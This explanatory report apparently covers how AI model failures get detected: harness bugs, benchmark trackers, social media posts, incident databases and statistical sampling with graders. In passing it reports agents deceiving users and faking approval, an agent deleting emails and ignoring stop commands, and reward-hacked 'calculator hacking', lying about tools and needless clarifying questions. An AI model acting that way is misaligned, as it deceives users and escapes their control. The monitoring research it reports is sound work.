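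Afterwards Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn argues that the company relied too much on broad quality tests and apparently lacked unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known result. His criticism is fair for the third bug, since engineers could have compared the approximate method's results with exact ones without grading any answers. But the test would have had to run under the conditions that triggered the flaw.

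### Anthropic's product changes of 2026

The faults of March and April 2026 were in the harness, the software that gives a model instructions, stores its history and runs its tools. The model itself had not changed, so testing it alone would not have revealed the faults. Companies that used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Some Claude Code users had complained that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence and a large gain in speed, and it judged that acceptable. Users soon began saying that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, so someone looking only at usage figures could have concluded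 that they were content. After more complaints, the company reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

The second change had a bug. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can later see why it made an edit. To save computing costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

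The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug probably also left a trace in telemetry. Providers cache recently processed text to avoid processing it again, and the deletions made the cached text unusable. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Engineers could have seen the difference by comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones, but only if they already suspected that a pause mattered.

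The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic immediately withdrew the limit.

Because the faults overlapped, people reported very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but again could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. Meanwhile, the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame (Nolan, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, 2026).

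Stella Laurenzo, a customer who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, analysed her team's own records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claw Times reports that the average number of times Claude read code before changing it had fallen from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected Claude stopping too early or avoiding responsibility had never been triggered before 8 March, but by the end of the month it had averaged ten violations a day. Her team did consistently difficult work, so its records covered one kind of use, in which a change could stand out.

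The counts could show when the change happened, but not why. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed part of the explanation. He wrote that an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users had affected only the display, not the reasoning itself.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release more gradually any changes that might reduce intelligence.

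### What independent trackers can detect

Outsiders can check for a decline by running the same tests every day. Marginlab, a group that evaluates programming assistants, gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. It tests the complete product because the same model can perform quite differently in a different harness (the software that runs the model), according to Marginlab's *The State of AI Coding Assistants*. The tasks stay the same, so users' growing projects and rising expectations cannot explain a lower score.

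The main weakness is the small number of tasks. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must exceed about 13.8 percentage points to count as significant on a single day, 4.8 points over a week and 2.3 points over a month. A real drop of exactly the threshold size would cross it only about half the time. If Claude Code passes about half the tasks, then by the rule of thumb, comparing two single days would reliably reveal only drops of about 28 points or more. Repeating the same tasks helps somewhat, because it removes differences in difficulty between samples. But the length limit of April 2026, which lowered the score on Anthropic's own test by 3%, lasted four days. That was enough time for 200 tasks, which would reliably reveal only drops of about 14 points or more.

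In late January 2026 the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the past month, and hundreds of people discussed it on Hacker News. An engineer from the Claude Code team replied there that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and that the team had removed it on 28 January, as soon as they found it. That fault probably does not explain the whole decline, some of which may have had another cause or been chance. The tracker's graph began on 8 January, and a fault lasting two or three days could lower a three-week average by four points only if the score fell by roughly 30 to 45 points on those days. A co-creator of the original SWE-bench tests recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, though he acknowledged that such tests can be costly.

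Even a much larger tracker would miss faults that its tasks never trigger. If it runs each task without a break, it never resumes a session after an hour's pause, so it could not have detected the bug of 26 March. With 50 tasks a day, it would have encountered the misrouting bug of early August 2025 only about once every two or three days.

A score can also stay level while the work gets worse in ways the tests don't check. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software project maintainers judged code that AI models wrote for SWE-bench tasks. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests.

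## Social media posts, news reports and incident databases

A user who gets a bad response can post it publicly instead of reporting it to the provider. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only a few days after users complained about it publicly, and in July 2025 the software company Replit changed its programming agent after a customer wrote on X that the agent had deleted a live database. Such posts are one of the few ways outsiders can see parts of other people's conversations with a model.

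### How a failure spreads

Most public failures first come to light when a user posts a screenshot on social media. Others then type the same request to see whether they get the same result. If enough of them do, journalists write about it, and the provider removes the output, corrects the model or disputes the story.

A screenshot of a failure becomes evidence when other people can reproduce it, but this works only for failures that happen often. If a request fails half the time, ten people who each try it once will almost certainly see at least one failure. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance that any of them sees one is below 10%, and the person who posted the screenshot will look mistaken or dishonest. Other people also usually can't reproduce a failure that occurred late in a long conversation or depended on the user's own files.

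The failures that spread best are short, funny or shocking, fit in one screenshot, and contain a mistake that readers can see without looking anything up. Advice to put glue on a pizza has all of these properties. Telling a tenant the wrong notice period has almost none, because the answer is dull and looks correct to anyone who doesn't know the law. If a chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with someone's delusion, no single page of the conversation may look alarming. Many failures at work also stay private because employees aren't allowed to publish their employer's code or documents.

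### Google's AI Overviews and Grok

On 14 May 2024, Google began showing users across the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and placed above the search results. About eight days later, screenshots of absurd overviews were widespread on social media. One advised adding an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, a tip from an 11-year-old joke on the forum Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, advice from the satirical newspaper The Onion. By 24 May, Google was removing individual overviews. On 30 May, its head of search, Liz Reid, published an explanation and announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts.

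Reid wrote that Google had tested the feature on typical searches, and that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. She also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Readers could not easily check which were real, because repeating the search would not reproduce a forged overview or a real one that Google had removed.

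She wrote in the post that Google had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. But an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy, so the figure does not measure how often the overviews misinformed people.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. When users tag it in a post, it replies publicly from its own account. According to xAI, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 exposed Grok to outdated instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Over the next day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the replies on the afternoon of 8 July, after the update had been live for 16 hours,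 and said that evening that it was deleting the posts. It published an apology and a technical explanation on 12 July.

Google took about ten days from launch to start removing bad overviews, while xAI took less than one day to stop Grok. This is partly because Grok praised Hitler, which is more alarming than an overview recommending glue on pizza. Grok's replies were also public as soon as they were posted, so people could see them without relying on screenshots. Until xAI deleted a reply, anyone could confirm it was real by opening Grok's account.

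The same fault might have lasted much longer in a private chatbot. Grok was matching the tone of the people it answered, so many of those who received the worst replies had invited them and had little reason to complain. Other people drew attention to the fault because they could read the replies.

### Searching X for misbehaving agents

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, used posts on X to look for scheming by any provider's models. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a model disobeys or conceals something but does not clearly do both.

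They narrowed down the posts in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. It kept 183,420, or 5.4%.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which scheming-related behaviour was a likelier explanation than an ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
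4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and were left with 698 incidents.

The paper calls the 183,420 posts transcripts, but the cheap model had only flagged them as possibly describing the behaviour in question. Most of the 698 incidents scored near the bottom of the accepted range, with 516 at 5, one at 8 and none at 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and published a blog post accusing a volunteer maintainer of prejudice after he rejected it. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released it, and then told the user that the approval had come from them.

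The scoring instructions excluded ordinary mistakes. An invented fact counted only if there was some sign that the model invented it to achieve a goal. The study therefore does not measure how often people post about false answers, which are probably a much more common failure.

#### Checks for fakes and false alarms

A link to a shared chat opens a copy on the provider's site, so the researchers consider it impossible to alter. Anyone can edit a screenshot, but screenshots are often the only record of what a programming agent did. The researchers told the scoring model to give zero to any post without a transcript, to reject jokes, scams and advertising, and to mark down stories with missing context. If two scores seemed to fit, the model had to give the lower one.

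These checks remove careless fakes, but a plausible forgery could pass. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the background of some cases and suggest that anyone who needs more certainty could contact the people who posted them. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report side effects of medicines, because individual reports may be unreliable but together they can still show where to investigate.

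To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus. That is a good result for judging individual posts, but it is weak evidence that the total of 895 is accurate. Only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly accepted one in every 400 posts, about half of the 895 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 selected posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

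### What a rising count can show

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were simply talking more about the subject, the study compared this rise with two other trends on X. Posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold, and posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold. Incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of the posts that passed the screening. The upward trend remained after a statistical model adjusted for the daily volume of both kinds of post.

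General growth in discussion therefore does not explain the rise. But the number of incidents that researchers find depends on three things:

incidents found = amount of use × failure rate × share of failures that someone posts with good evidence

The use of agents, the likelihood that users post about a failure, and the failure rate could each have grown. If use had doubled and users had become one and a half times as likely to post a convincing screenshot when something went wrong, the failure rate would have risen by a factor of 4.9 / (2 × 1.5), or about 1.6. If use had grown 4.9-fold and the likelihood of posting had stayed the same, the failure rate would not have risen.

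Calculating a rate from the count would require knowing the total amount of use in which an agent could have misbehaved, which a search of X can't show. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and list new models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes of the rise. Several popular agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, which can act on a user's email and other accounts. The researchers are confident that the true rate of such behaviour is higher than their data suggest, because many users don't notice it, don't post about it or may not share their work. They say only the developers' internal monitoring data could show how much higher.

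They still think the method can reveal trends and sudden spikes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They separate the same three factors and argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers when reporting biases stay stable. For example, if people always post one failure in 10,000, then posts double when failures double.

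People's reporting habits may have changed during the study. On 23 February 2026, in the study's final month, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. Of the 895 high-scoring posts, 112 were about this event. The researchers counted them as a single incident, so the repetition did not inflate the total. But the story may have led other people to post about their own agents, and merging duplicates cannot correct for that.

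The team's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Sina's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact figures as 306 and 158. Both outlets present the total of 1,664 as the figure for 2026.

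The increase looks smaller beside the original study, which found 319 incidents from 9 February to 12 March, or about ten a day. June had about five a day, and July had ten again. July may still have set a record for a calendar month, since the earlier peak was spread over two. If the observatory kept its method the same, the daily count fell by half in the spring and then recovered. Agents may have behaved better for a while, and people may also have lost interest in posting about them. The observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, which could help explain the drop.

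### How incident databases collect cases

Incident databases are meant to preserve cases that would otherwise be forgotten once news coverage ends. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely mainly on news reports, but the OECD's monitor is assembled by software rather than by people, as the AI Incident Database is.

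Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether each report describes a new incident, and they number the new ones. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an editor's summary of recent additions, lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. In May, Atherton had reported 109 for the previous three months. The 36% increase is in additions to the database, and many of the events had happened long before. One of them, in which an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on legal precedents invented by AI, dates from August 2024.

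The editors' own research also affects how many incidents the database records. After reading about manipulated videos in Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and the database gained a large group of incidents from a small country. He warns readers not to treat such groups as a measure of how often harm occurs. The Kosovan stories had received little or no attention abroad, which shows how much the database can miss without such searches.

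The OECD's monitor starts with a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly cause harm; and everything else. The models classify each article separately, and the monitor gives each event the most common label among its articles. The same page lists the number of incidents and hazards found each day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. In autumn 2026 the monitor held about 18,700 incidents and hazards.

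The software adds articles to an event for only four days. This works for a crash or a viral screenshot, which gets most of its coverage at once. The OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to list later articles as a separate event, so a failure whose consequences emerge over months could appear several times.

The two databases can count the same events very differently. The monitor has a single entry, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, for the nearly 700 cases in the London study, because the news event was the study's publication. The AI Incident Database gave Yue's emails their own entry, but added it more than two months after the event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X.

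### What reliance on news leaves out

A failure reaches these databases only if a journalist considers it newsworthy, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database receives only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all the reports it receives are in English. The number of articles attached to an incident does not reliably show how much attention it received, because one volunteer often submits most of them.

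Large companies attract more coverage than small ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. It found that more of the incidents were linked to OpenAI than to any listed company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI also has far more users than most AI companies, so this ranking does not show whether its models fail more often.

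News outlets also tend to report sudden harm more than gradual harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases and concluded that the databases probably undercount problems such as growing dependence on a chatbot, which seldom produce a single event to report. Every case reached the databases through an adult or an institution, such as a journalist, a regulator or someone bringing a lawsuit, and none contained a child's own account.

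Some failures that would make poor screenshots still reach the news because somebody has a duty or a motive to check the model's work. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, 19 involved errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents, many of them invented citations. A false citation looks like a real one, but in court the opposing lawyers and the judge may look it up, and the judge's criticism is usually public. The same invented citation in an internal company memo would probably never reach a database.

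Changes in journalists' interest also make trends in reported incidents unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes how public excitement about AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while routine failures lose their news value as people get used to them. It suggests that the loss of coverage is probably much the larger effect. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorted the cases in the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and found that some were gaining a share of the coverage while others were losing it. A theme can lose coverage even if incidents of that kind are as common as before.

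The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. This share has the wrong denominator for a failure rate, because it would fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if the models failed just as often.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the AI Incident Database to count conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nine of these 12 entries described individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the other three, which summarised harm to many people. One of those three relied on OpenAI's statement of how many of its users were affected, which journalists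 could not have worked out from public posts.

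## Estimating failure rates from a sample of conversations

A provider that stores conversations can estimate how often its model fails by checking a random sample, whether or not the users complained, and dividing the number of failures by the number of conversations checked. A count of public posts can't give this rate because it doesn't include the total number of conversations. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, advise developers to start with a random sample. If few problems turn up, they suggest writing requests designed to make the model fail.

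### What a random sample can show

If reviewers find k failures in n randomly chosen conversations, the estimated failure rate is k/n. For rare failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√k of that estimate, so it is 20% of the estimate with 100 failures and as large as the estimate with four. Precision therefore depends on how many failures the reviewers find. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, they need to read a million conversations to expect 100 cases. At a minute per conversation, this would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

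As with ratings, the rate depends on whether the provider counts conversations or responses. If each response has a 1% chance of failing, about 18% of conversations with 20 responses contain a failure.

Reviewers who find no failures in a sample can still estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper bound is about 1% for a sample of 300 conversations and 0.003% for a sample of 100,000.

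Even a failure rate of 0.003% can mean many failures. ChatGPT received an estimated 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, finding no failures in a sample of 100,000 messages would be compatible with 78,000 failures a day.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million (1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5%). For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the provider would need a sample of 30 million. People can't read that many conversations, so providers use graders, which are models or classifiers that label whether each conversation contains a given failure.

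### When most of the flags are false

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and specificity is the share of sound conversations it leaves unflagged. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Those are good scores, but here is what happens in a million conversations:

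| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. A provider that used the flagged share as its failure rate would report 0.109%, eleven times the true rate. False flags outnumber correct ones because the grader can wrongly flag any sound conversation, and there are 10,000 of those for every failure.

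The false flags also make changes in the failure rate harder to detect. If the failure became twice as common, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, from about 1,090 to 1,180. That increase is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for telling a real change from chance.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models. It starts from the two sources of flags:

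flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the flagged share is 0.00109, so the numerator is 0.00109 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00009. Dividing by 0.899 gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate.

The correction worked because the example gave the exact specificity. In practice, a provider has to estimate specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of conversations labelled by hand. If the provider assumed a specificity of 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the formula would give 6.6 failures in 10,000 instead of 1. If it assumed 99.89%, the formula would give a negative number. A much larger error in sensitivity has little effect. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 1.1 in 10,000.

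Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate that explains the difference. Written for failure rates, it is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here f is the flagged share of n graded conversations, π is the prevalence of failures, Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of conversations that people have labelled as sound and as failures. When failures are rare, π² is close to zero and (1 − π)² is close to one, so uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost nothing to the uncertainty in the estimated prevalence, while uncertainty about specificity has nearly full weight.

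With 10,000 labelled sound conversations, the provider would expect about ten false flags. If it counted ten, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18, and across that range the corrected prevalence falls from about 7 in 10,000 to below zero. Estimating the prevalence to within 50% would take about 1.9 million labelled sound conversations, which would be more work than reading the original million.

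The method is much more practical for common failures. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 labelled examples are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width is useful when a model gets a third of its answers wrong, but not when it fails 0.01% of the time.

This problem has occurred with real data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether the items a model recommended were in the catalogue it was supposed to choose from. For a film catalogue, the grader's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The formula gives a negative number whenever the flagged share is smaller than the expected share of false flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows a common convention and replaces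 negative results with zero, but such a zero means only that the rate could not be distinguished from the grader's errors.

A small calibration set can also make a comparison inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The 48 labelled examples per condition were too few to rule out a true difference of zero.

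The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a grader that flags at random, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable as it gets small. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the correction divides zero by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a check in *Catching One in Five*. Their company makes an assistant that takes food and drink orders, and its automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 scripted test conversations, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

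The model that graded the ordering assistant wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the company had never connected the grader's output to the pass-or-fail check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues also found that their automatic checks more often caught faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depended on earlier turns, such as confirming an order that contained dairy after the customer had mentioned an allergy. A check's sensitivity to one kind of failure can therefore be a very poor estimate of its sensitivity to another.

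### Reading more of the suspicious conversations

A provider can avoid much of the problem with specificity by having people check the flagged conversations. In the example, they would read 1,090 conversations instead of a million and confirm 90 failures. The false flags would still take time to read but would no longer distort the estimate. To find out how many failures the grader missed, they would also have to read some unflagged conversations.

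This is a form of stratified sampling. The provider divides its traffic into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others. To get the overall rate, it weights each group's result by that group's share of all traffic:

estimated rate = W₁ × k₁/n₁ + W₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

For each group, W is its share of traffic, n is the number of conversations read and k is the number of failures found.

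Suppose reviewers read all 1,090 flagged conversations and 10,000 of the 998,910 unflagged ones. They find 90 failures in the first group and most likely none in the second. An ordinary random sample of the same size would contain about one failure, so stratification gives them far more cases to study. If they forgot to apply the weights, they would divide 90 by 11,090 and report a rate of 0.8%, about 80 times too high.

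But the unflagged group still leaves the total uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of 10,000 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.03%, or about 300 missed failures across the whole group. The total could therefore be anywhere from 90 to about 390. If the reviewers found one failure in that sample, it would represent about 100 in the group and more than double their estimate. Stratified sampling gives a precise estimate only for the part of the traffic where the provider already knows what to look for.

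### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI faced these problems when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. The figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, are:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
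| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) pointed out that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users was over a million people a week. By the same calculation, about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

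These figures estimate how many people were in difficulty, not how often the model responded badly. OpenAI said a recent update had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by about 65% for both psychosis and suicide, but it gave no starting rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many bad responses remained. It also reported that acceptable responses in a test of difficult mental-health conversations had risen from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models tended to handle them badly, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Estimating a failure rate for ordinary use from these scores would require weights that correct for how the conversations were chosen.

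OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and said they might change materially. It explained that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. In a footnote, it acknowledged that catching a useful share of real cases means tolerating false positives, which may outnumber the true ones.

The post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of OpenAI's graders. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 0.01% of messages, enough to account for an entire reported rate of 0.01%. False flags can inflate the share of users even more, because each user sends many messages. If one flagged message were enough to count a user, and a typical user sent 30 messages a week, a false-flag rate of one in 100,000 would wrongly count about 0.03% of users.

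Human labels are imperfect too. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimates are good evidence that the number of people affected is large, but a drop from 0.07% to 0.05% in a later report could as easily come from a new definition or a better grader as from a change in the users.

### Forecasting failures by replaying conversations

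Sampling normally measures failures after users have met them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation that uses samples of old conversations to forecast how often a new model will fail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
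2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use a grader to count each known kind of failure, and treat the rate as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

Old conversations are more varied than prompts that testers write, and they are harder for a model to distinguish from real use. When asked whether a conversation came from a test, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and almost all of the conventional tests.

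The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts and some other traffic. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations for 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, but one covered remarks in the model's reasoning that it was being tested.

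#### How blind the forecast was

For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. One was that someone had entered the earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. They corrected both mistakes and reported how the results changed.

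#### Results against two simpler forecasts

The first rival forecast assumed that each failure would be as common with GPT-5.4 as it had been with GPT-5.2. The second used OpenAI's existing tests, made up of difficult prompts from real conversations, and converted the scores into failure rates using the relationship between the two in earlier models. This second forecast was available for nine categories.

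To score a forecast p against K flagged responses out of N, the researchers used

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the actual count. They had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, and the data did not support this. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). In the version before the corrections it had won 12 categories, still without reaching significance (p = 0.20).

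The simulation did better against the difficult prompts, outperforming them in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), down from eight before the corrections (p = 0.006). Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome, Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmation.

A selection of the rates, in flagged responses per 100,000, shows how uneven the forecasts were:

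| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

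The forecast that lying about tools would triple was a success, and a forecast of no change would have missed the increase. The poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out that gain in the average score, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because those matter most when deciding whether to release a model. Across three releases, the simulation could be compared with the difficult prompts on 13 such changes. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, the simulation also came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only three of the nine that changed less.

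The last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecast of no change is necessarily off by at least 1.5 times in any category that changed by that much. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The direction of change is better evidence, since the simulation and the prompts could each have predicted it rightly or wrongly.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a measured rate of 10 in 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. That is close enough to tell a rare failure from a common one. But the same grader produced the forecast and the measurement. If it wrongly flagged one sound response in 10,000, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to both figures and make them agree more closely. The study shows that simulation can often predict the rate the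 grader will measure, but how close that is to the true failure rate depends on the grader's accuracy.

#### The miss on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. In a December 2025 post that Jayjader quoted in an online forum, OpenAI traced this behaviour to a training fault that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and said the behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deception in deployment.

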